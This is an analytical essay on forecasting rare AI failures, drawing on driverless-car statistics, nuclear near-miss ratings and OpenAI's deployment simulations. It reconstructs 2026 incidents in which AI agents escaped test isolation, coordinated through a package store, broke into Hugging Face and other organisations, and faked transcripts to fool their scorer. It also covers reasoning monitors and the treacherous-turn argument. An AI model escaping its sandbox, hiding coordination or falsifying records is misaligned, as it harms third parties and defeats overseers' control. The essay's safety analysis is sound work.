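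Deaths are too rare to compare driverless cars with human drivers on deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths in 220.6 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 9% chance of causing none over that distance. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. One death would raise the distance needed to show that a fleet matches the human rate from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two would raise it to about 580 million.

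The comparison could also be biased in ways that the intervals do not cover. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, and the comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo uses police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three serious cases among the unknowns would double the count and reduce the 94% to 88%. Its cars sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt, but airbags deploy either way, and the reduction in airbag deployments is about the same. People also fail to report some of their own crashes, which makes the human rate look too low, and Waymo corrects for this only in the any-injury figures. None of these biases seems large enough to reverse the result for injuries.

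In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, outside researchers Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance against 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The more automated vehicles were generally less likely to crash in most similar situations, but more likely to in some. The data cover only crashes, not the miles driven without one, so they are better suited to comparing the circumstances of crashes than to estimating a rate per mile.

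### From near-collisions to crashes

Near-collisions are the most obvious statistical precursors of crashes. Traffic researchers often measure them by time-to-collision, the time left before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of two seconds.

Suppose cameras at a junction record 1,000 encounters a year with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds, 100 below one second, and 10 below half a second. Each half-second drop makes encounters ten times rarer, so extending the trend to zero gives one crash a year. Jones and colleagues used the same kind of extrapolation for language models; here the score is time-to-collision.

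Time-to-collision is also useful in simulation. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that nobody can formally verify that a driverless car drives correctly, because the rules of correct driving have too many exceptions. For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. The paper instead proposes estimating the probability that the shortest time-to-collision falls below a safety threshold in ordinary traffic.

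Checking the extrapolation against real crashes takes a long time. If the junction averages one crash a year, five years of records could easily contain anywhere from one to ten crashes. Researchers can combine data from many junctions, but the pooled result may hide large errors at some of them. Checking a forecast of deaths would take far more data.

The method fails when severe crashes do not develop from near-collisions. An attentive driver who brakes late has many close calls and few crashes, but a driver who has fallen asleep may hit something at full speed without having had a close call first. Similarly, a driverless car that doesn't detect a pedestrian won't brake, and a record from its own sensors won't include a near-collision.

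Waymo's figures offer a rough check on extrapolating from milder crashes to worse ones. Human drivers have about 14 crashes with serious or fatal injuries for every 100 in which an airbag deploys. At that ratio, Waymo's 66 airbag crashes would correspond to nine serious ones, but Waymo had three. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

The mix of crashes probably explains part of the difference. Of the airbag crashes expected from human drivers, more than half were between vehicles at intersections and 13% were front-to-rear. For Waymo, 17% were between vehicles at intersections and 42% were front-to-rear. A forecaster using the human ratio would have overestimated Waymo's serious crashes by a factor of three. The same ratio would underestimate serious crashes for a fleet whose main weakness was failing to see pedestrians at night.

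Very minor crashes are probably even less informative. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo had to report changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Crashes this minor, such as parking scrapes, happen often enough to count accurately but have little in common with fatal collisions.

### The curse of rarity and accelerated simulation

As a car becomes safer, it produces fewer dangerous events for its developers to learn from. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) shows why this is a problem for training as well as testing. Each training step uses the data to estimate which change to a network's weights will improve it. If only a share ρ of the data is safety-critical, and the rest contributes nothing to that estimate on average, the rest still adds noise to it.

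Let Y be the adjustment that one example suggests. If the typical size of Y is the same for ordinary and critical examples, then

average of Y² over critical examples only, counting the others as zero = ρ × average of Y² over all examples

Discarding the ordinary examples therefore reduces the variance of the estimated adjustment by a factor of at least 1/ρ. If one example in a million is critical, a developer who keeps the ordinary examples would need at least a million times as much data to estimate the adjustment equally precisely.

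Liu and Feng note that they make these assumptions mainly to keep the theory simple. A car also learns a great deal from ordinary driving data, such as how to stay in its lane, so the result applies only to learning about danger. Developers also have to decide which examples are critical. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that these should include both crashes and collisions that the car narrowly avoided, because training needs examples of failure and success.

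Errors that are harmless on their own can also combine. A driverless car may be unaffected by misidentifying an object in one camera frame but can crash if it does so in many frames in a row. Successive frames show the same object in the same light, so these errors are not independent, and counting errors in single frames would not show how often long runs of errors occur.

Liu and Feng argue that the rarity of dangerous events is the essential problem, and that it doesn't matter whether their distribution has a long tail. This seems right for training, but the shape of the tail still matters for forecasting because it determines how much worse the next event could be than any on record.

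One of their proposed remedies is to create more dangerous events in simulation. Feng, Sun and colleagues did this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They used records of ordinary driving to build a simulated environment, then trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous moves when these would best test the car. They trained only on the safety-critical moments, for the reason above. They then reweighted the results, as in importance sampling. If the simulated drivers cut in front of the car 1,000 times as often as real ones, each crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash.

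Feng and colleagues tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. They report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary testing. If the same speed-up applied to deaths, 275 million miles of testing would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

The reweighting corrects for how often the simulated drivers misbehave, but it relies on the traffic model for their normal behaviour. If wrong-way drivers are ten times as common on real roads as in the model, the estimated risk from them will be a tenth of the true risk. The track tests also could not show whether the car's sensors would detect real vehicles, because the other vehicles were simulated. Liu and Feng acknowledge that inaccurate simulation can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. They also note that importance sampling becomes very inefficient in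 complicated traffic, so many methods handle only short scenes with a few other road users.

### A forecast checked against ChatGPT

Language model developers can observe much more use of their systems than car companies can. A common way to forecast from a test is to multiply the failure rate by the expected number of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this using 9,000 answers to 90 prompts for each model. It treats the answers as independent and the conditions of use as fixed, and describes the result as a first approximation. It also finds that the comparison between models depends on the definition of failure, such as whether nonsense counts.

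In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), all at OpenAI, compared forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad answers was the forecast. After release, they applied the same checks to conversations with the new model.

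The main test used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. The team had registered forecasts before release, but then improved the simulation and revised them. They fixed the final forecasts after the model was in use, before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
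|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting facts it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across this and two earlier releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The simulation was better at forecasting whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common. Among types whose frequency changed by at least half, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that had caused failures before, was right in seven.

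A test with no failures can reveal little about how often a model will fail in use. GPT-5 and its three successors never failed the usual test on extremism, but their failure rates in use were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 answers, respectively.

But the simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It scored better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half. Successive models often behave similarly, so a forecaster can do well on common failures by assuming no change. But that assumption gives a rate of zero for a catastrophe that has never happened.

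The worst forecast was for the calculator behaviour, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to the simulation by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in it. The results still differed from those in use, which ruled out a change in what users asked. They think the main reason was a difference in the software that generated the answers, which they say they have since corrected. Without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

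That is encouraging for common failures, but a rare failure might depend entirely on details that the simulation gets wrong. The method also regenerates only one answer at a time, so it could miss a failure that develops over a long conversation. Early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### The rarest failures the check could find

Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found none. To say how rare an unseen kind would have to be, they assumed that their search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. Keeping the chance of missing any of them below 5% requires each to appear about 20 times on average:

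20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.003%

A failure just below this rate would occur about once in 35,000 answers, or up to 75,000 times a day at ChatGPT's volume in June 2025. A catastrophic failure mode would have to be many orders of magnitude rarer to be tolerable, so this check provides almost no evidence about it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

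The researchers suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but that would not help if new abilities created risks that old conversations do not bring out. An earlier model, GPT-5.1, did introduce a new kind of misbehaviour, using the browser as a calculator, and the researchers found that their search would have caught it before release. But this is one fairly common behaviour, as they acknowledge, and they already knew about it.

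The same automated checker produced both the forecast and the measured rate. If it flags twice as many answers as it should in both, the forecast will still look accurate. For some kinds of deception, the checker also relies on the model's written reasoning to infer the model's intent.

Using real conversations greatly reduces the problem of models recognizing tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess whether a record came from a test or from ordinary use, it classified at least 98.9% of records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. On two other measures, which looked for signs that the model was reasoning about being tested or overseen, the simulated and real rates were within a factor of 2.6 of each other. A model that misbehaves only when it receives a specific rare signal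 would still behave normally in both real and simulated conversations.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues used records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions and had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A language model then judged which of two sessions, one real and one simulated, was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This is good evidence that simulations of typical sessions were realistic, though the judge may have missed differences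 that another model would notice.

Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use the public WildChat collection. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with the private ones. That error is smaller than might be expected, given that the WildChat conversations were from 2023 and 2024. The result also suggests that ordinary failures depend less on the exact mix of questions than the rarest failures do.

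### Reports without a count of use

Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect reports of harm, often from the press, with no record of how much people used the systems. A rising number of reports could mean that systems are failing more often, that more people are using them, or that journalists are paying more attention. If reports double while use grows sixfold, and people report the same share of failures, the failure rate has fallen by two thirds.

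Crash reports for driverless cars don't give a crash rate until someone adds the mileage. Reporting rules also differ. American regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, whereas driverless car operators must report even minor contact. Comparing the two sets of reports directly would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are.

Severe failures are also more likely to be reported. Suppose a database contains 100 minor AI failures and 10 severe ones, and that people report one minor failure in 10,000 but half of the severe ones. The true totals are then a million minor failures and 20 severe ones. Severe failures make up 9% of the reports but 0.002% of the failures. Near-failures that harm nobody are likely to be missing altogether unless the developer discloses them.

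A verified report in an incident database still proves that a failure mode exists, which no calculation from clean tests can do. A database could also help estimate how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, even without usage data. If people reported every loss above $10 million, the share above $100 million would depend on the shape of the tail and not on how many people used AI. The estimate would require enough large losses from similar causes.

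### Records of a changing system

The longest records combine many versions of a system. Waymo bases most of its comparisons on all its driverless miles because it says dividing them further would weaken the statistics. Its mileage has grown quickly, so recent versions count for more, but one version can still be worse than the rest without the average showing it.

A large fleet could test each version separately for serious injuries. If a new version drove 50 million miles without a serious-injury crash, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.06 per million miles, about a quarter of the human rate in Waymo's areas. For deaths, each version would need its own 275 million miles, unless the developer had good reason to believe it was no worse than the previous one. Waymo assesses each new version before release and later uses the crash record to confirm its assessment.

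Even a single version may not have a constant failure rate. Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's models week by week and found that the typical variation while one model was in use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from changes in users' questions, and some may have come from updates to the instructions OpenAI gives the model. A forecast based on the first weeks after release could therefore be wrong a few months later, even if the weights never changed.

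Mileage is the wrong measure for a failure that strikes the whole fleet at once, such as a faulty update that makes every car ignore red lights. Copies of a language model that share a flaw pose the same problem. A thousand days without such a fleet-wide failure would rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 67%, however far the cars drove.

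## Whether past AI failures had precursors

Usage records can give a failure rate, but they rarely show whether anyone could have predicted a particular failure. That requires reconstructing the weeks before the failure, which developers and outside researchers have done for several AI failures of 2025 and 2026. None was catastrophic, and most happened in tests rather than ordinary use, although AI agents did break into real computers.

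Hindsight makes precursors easy to find. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group rated the ending it was given as more likely than did people who were told no ending. They also rated the facts pointing to that ending as more relevant, and were mostly unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Similarly, an investigator who knows about a break-in can find odd log entries from weeks earlier, and researchers who study only populations that collapsed find warning signals in chance fluctuations.

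An earlier event was a usable warning only if someone knew about it at the time, could act on it, and could tell it apart from the many odd events that lead to nothing. So it matters when people learned of each event, as well as when it happened.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. A misleading water-level reading made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and its core suffered no damage.

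Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote memos over the next few months urging the company to send new instructions to the operators of its other reactors. The company had not done so by 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake at nearly full power. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

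Davis-Besse was a real warning, because experts recognised its importance more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident. But it was less obvious at the time than it looks now. The presidential commission that investigated the accident counted nine earlier times when such valves had stuck open in the manufacturer's reactors, none of which caused a meltdown.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has rated near misses since 1979. Its analysts take what went wrong as given and calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. If two independent safeguards remained and each fails one time in 100, this conditional probability is one in 10,000. The programme counts an event as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

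Near misses rated in this way can also give a rough accident rate. If near misses with conditional probabilities c₁, c₂ and so on occur over T years of reactor operation, then

accident rate ≈ (c₁ + c₂ + …) / T

Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce 59 near misses, each rated by the probability that it would have become an accident: 50 at 10^-5, eight at 10^-3 and one at 0.05. The ratings add up to 0.0585, which gives an estimate of about one accident in 17,000 reactor-years, even though no accident has happened. This estimate depends heavily on the worst near miss, which contributes 85% of the total. It also leaves out any kind of accident that no near miss has resembled.

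Nobody can yet estimate how likely an AI near miss was to become a catastrophe. Nuclear analysts can do this for reactors because they know which pumps and valves would still have had to fail before the core melted, and they have records of how often each one fails. There is no comparable list of remaining safeguards for an AI agent that has escaped its test environment.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

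The best-documented AI case is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were supposed to work without internet access, but they reached the internet through an internal store of software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded private code.

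Three outside researchers, Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the package store as a message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had unsolvable tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored them worked.

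OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the test machines connected. The security firm Irregular provided the test environment. Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies, according to the Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

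The dates, all in 2026, show how little anyone outside the companies could have known before the attack on Hugging Face:

| Event | Happened | Developer learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents leave one another messages in the package store | From 12 May | About 26 May | August |
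| OpenAI agents use a flaw in the store to reach the internet | 26 May | Around the same time | August |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Late July | September |
| OpenAI agents gain administrator control of the store | 26 June | Partly on 27 June, fully on 5 July | August |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |

Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google learned of its incidents from Irregular and at first chose not to publish them because they had caused no damage. Google confirmed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

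Long delays before disclosure are normal. The security company Manifold has compiled 59 public incidents in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. The true median is probably longer, because the list omits incidents that companies have not yet disclosed. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, so a disclosure after the typical delay would have come too late to help anyone else prepare.

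### Which of these events were usable warnings

The Claude incidents could not have served as a warning in April, because nobody had noticed them. Of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, six were involved in the break-ins. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of those six. But a full search was feasible, since Anthropic found all three incidents by the day after it began looking.

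An earlier search might have prevented one of Google's break-ins. At both Anthropic and Google, a model had instructions to attack a fictional company with the same name as a real one, on a system that should have been offline. If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the first Claude incident in April, Irregular would have had a reason to check its other tests before Google's in May, though perhaps only a few weeks to do so.

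At OpenAI, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store as early as 8 May. Its task was to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not access. Four days later, another agent with a missing file left a note asking others to share it, and the note became the first message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store, and an internal team had seen both the messages and some forbidden internet access.

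This was a fair warning that the isolation did not work, but a much weaker warning of a large coordinated attack. In May, agents had even used other people's exposed Hugging Face passwords. That now looks like practice for the later attack, but OpenAI has found no evidence that those events were connected to it.

The alert of 27 June was more specific. A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. Scanning is expected in a hacking test, but staff also found that agents were passing messages through the package store and using it to move around the network, which was not part of the test. They advised that the run did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later, from the same test and through the same store.

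OpenAI had its best chance to stop the agents on 5 July, when its staff found that agents had taken over the store with an administrator's powers. Staff shut the store down, repaired the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and they soon found another unknown flaw. Staff had treated the problem as faulty software, but the agents' behaviour was at least as much to blame. According to OpenAI, the leaders of its incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered, although other staff had known about the messages for weeks.

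Stopping the run on 27 June probably would not have prevented the attack, which came from later runs, after OpenAI had already rebuilt the store once. To prevent it, someone would have had to combine the May sightings with the June alert and conclude that the models would keep looking for ways out.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. But Axios relied on OpenAI's report, and Wijk and colleagues had no remit to examine the incidents in training or how OpenAI handled them. Almost everything known about who saw which signals therefore comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are credible because they are embarrassing, but it may have missed other signals or not published them.

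### Signs in the training records

After the attack, OpenAI searched the written reasoning from earlier training and test runs. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of the system. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about equally common throughout the run, but serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply, so tracking only the number of messages would have missed the change.

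These were statistical precursors, and they also helped cause the failure. Training sometimes rewarded agents for succeeding by forbidden means, which made them more likely to use such means again. OpenAI trained the main model during the same weeks that agents had the improvised message board and a route to the internet. Finding the problem in May could therefore have both warned of the attack and made it less likely.

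Some of the conditions that set it off were also visible in advance. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 went unsolved by every model in OpenAI's tests, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join.

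OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The agents that tried to get out or left notes in May also had tasks they could not finish, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent. Although the combination may have been unexpected, a forecaster with full access could have listed all three factors by June. It is much less certain that the forecaster would have predicted an attack on another company.

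OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because agents wrote openly about cheating, and the message board was active for about three days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI improved its searches after learning what to look for. A fair test would also count how often the monitor raises false alarms on ordinary runs, because staff who receive hundreds of them may dismiss a real one, as they did in June.

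### Warnings before a release

Testers sometimes notice a problem before a model reaches the public. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. By its account, some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the results of the standard tests looked good, none of the pre-release tests measured flattery, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

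In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite choice and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. These results were easier to act on than a tester's feeling that something was off, and the attack on Hugging Face had just shown what such behaviour could lead to.

The GPT-4o signal turned out to be correct, but nobody will learn whether the Astra signal was correct, at least for that version. If a developer heeds a warning and nothing happens, heeding it may have prevented a disaster, or the warning may have been a false alarm. A record of past failures will therefore overrepresent ignored warnings relative to warnings that prevented a failure.

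### Failures with little or no earlier sign

None of these investigations concluded that a failure came without an earlier sign. The Claude incidents come closest, because Anthropic lists several checks that it and Irregular should have made but no earlier alert that they ignored. The set-up was wrong from the start, and each model went from an ordinary task to a real break-in within a single run.

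Even so, one run contained a clear precursor early enough to act on. Claude Mythos 5 was preparing to publish a harmful software package, and early in its reasoning it wrote that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Someone reading the reasoning as it appeared could have stopped the run, but nobody was reading it then.

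A later incident closely resembled the OpenAI case. The research company Trajectory Labs was testing how agents behave when given an impossible task and told never to give up. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems from a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. On 20 October 2026, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and confidential records, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of reporting by BleepingComputer. Some agents got back to the real site after researchers had moved the experiment to a copy. Trajectory Labs said that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

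By then the Hugging Face reports, which identified impossible tasks and persistence as causes, had been public for almost two months. The October incident is some evidence that the causes of this failure mode carry over to another developer's model. It also shows that reporting a precursor publicly does not ensure that the next experimenters will take enough precautions.

US banks have limited what their own AI agents can access and how long they can run, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). They did so after models bypassed safeguards elsewhere, although no bank had suffered such an incident.

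### The limits of a few selected cases

Even if every failure in a small sample had precursors, the share of all failures with precursors would remain quite uncertain. If that share were 47%, four failures chosen at random and independent of one another would all have precursors about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). Finding precursors in all four would therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only shares below 47%.

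The real cases are much weaker evidence than that. Most involve agents in hacking tests within a few months of each other, and several involve Irregular's test environments. Investigators also examined them because something had gone wrong. A failure with a long series of odd events is easier to discover, and one that left no trace would probably not be on the list.

The cases also give no rate of false alarms. OpenAI found that agents had improvised ways of communicating during the training of several of its models, but its report does not include how often this led to nothing worse. Without that figure, nobody can calculate the chance that the next message board will lead to an attack.

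The outside investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it could not determine whether the behaviour developed gradually. METR wants investigators to have enough access to find out how misbehaviour arose, including whether it emerged suddenly and which training runs reinforced it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

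### Deciding in advance what counts as a warning

Writing down the warning signs before anything happens helps guard against hindsight bias. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* does this with a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs that would precede an attack and then watch for them. Its seven signs for AI are scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal, and gradually drifting away from safe behaviour.

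The Institute then sets warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 includes a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, people can no longer correct the system and the harm is large.

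The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale because the levels combine where a sign appears with how serious it is. The attack happened during a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but agents acquired resources without permission, tried to conceal what they had done and harmed another company, which suggests level 4. A dangerous agent can cause serious harm even during a test if the test is badly isolated.

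The scale may also be triggered too easily to help with timing. The Institute says that all seven signs had appeared in both experiments and real use when it introduced the scheme, so the level was already at least 2. The levels also aren't probabilities, so nobody knows how much more likely a disaster is at level 4 than at level 3, whereas a nuclear near miss rated at one in 1,000 is ten times as worrying as one rated at one in 10,000.

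Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center instead used a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out how it came about. They imagined a terrorist attack in which AI helped cause harm above the thresholds in California's law. Stephen Casper, a co-author, described the results in the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. He expects the AI in such an attack to be either a poorly safeguarded commercial model or an open model that anyone can download and modify.

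Casper thinks such an attack will happen eventually and could be a credible risk within months or a year or two, but he would not say when. One useful leading indicator in the pre-mortem is that open models have followed the most advanced closed ones by about six months, so what a closed model can do now suggests what anyone may soon be able to download. This helps to forecast when a dangerous ability will spread, but not whether someone will use it, and it is little help in forecasting failures that nobody intended.

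### Whether smaller failures will come first

The Institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually. The best argument for this view is that many AI systems of different abilities are in use at the same time. Some will misbehave before they can do great harm, or clumsily enough for people to notice. A catastrophe could come without warning only if every earlier system had behaved well or escaped notice.

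The best-known argument against expecting precursors is the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system with harmful goals would have a reason to cooperate while it was weak, since people could still correct it, and to act on those goals only once it was strong enough to succeed. If it were capable enough to judge its own chances, it would not make the clumsy early attempts that could have served as precursors.

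A small calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose each harmful attempt has a probability c of causing a catastrophe and a probability v of failing in a way that people notice. Otherwise it fails unseen. A catastrophe comes before any warning if k attempts fail unseen and the next succeeds. Adding this up over every possible k gives

c + (1 − c − v)c + (1 − c − v)²c + … = c / (c + v)

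If one attempt in 1,000 causes a catastrophe and one in five fails visibly, the chance that a catastrophe comes without warning is about 0.5%. If only one in 1,000 fails visibly, the chance is 50%. On Bostrom's account, the risk of catastrophe is high from the first attempt and visible failures are very unlikely, whereas on the Institute's account, the risk starts low and people notice most failures.

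The formula assumes that attempts are independent and come one at a time. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so thousands of them could make the same attempt on the same day, leaving no time to act on a warning. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack quickly joined in.

The incidents of 2026 partly support the gradual view, because several smaller failures came before the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack itself was far from a catastrophe. Agents also stated their intentions in their reasoning, which made the attack much easier to reconstruct. But the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed before Anthropic contacted them, so a real break-in can easily go unnoticed.

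In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The investigation made one particularly worrying finding, that agents worked hard on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, apparently to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked results, all of them small tests, and the search for them missed at least one that the investigators already knew about.

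OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received, unless OpenAI's monitors use a different record. The agents did not hide their reasoning, and the steps they took to set up the fakes were still visible. If a later model could also remove those traces, v in the formula would fall, and the same number of harmful attempts would produce fewer warnings.

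## How well people forecast rare catastrophes

Assessors have to use judgement where tests and incident records leave gaps. For example, they have to choose a starting confidence for conservative Bayesian inference, or decide how close a near miss came to disaster when learning from it. In many surveys, people estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly instead of calculating it.

### A tournament with two answers

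In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about events up to two years ahead. From June to October they made forecasts, argued with one another and could earn money for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results, to which the last row adds the forecasts for AI:

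| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here meant about 800 million deaths, far above the threshold in California's law. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Months of argument changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

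The choice of participants may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

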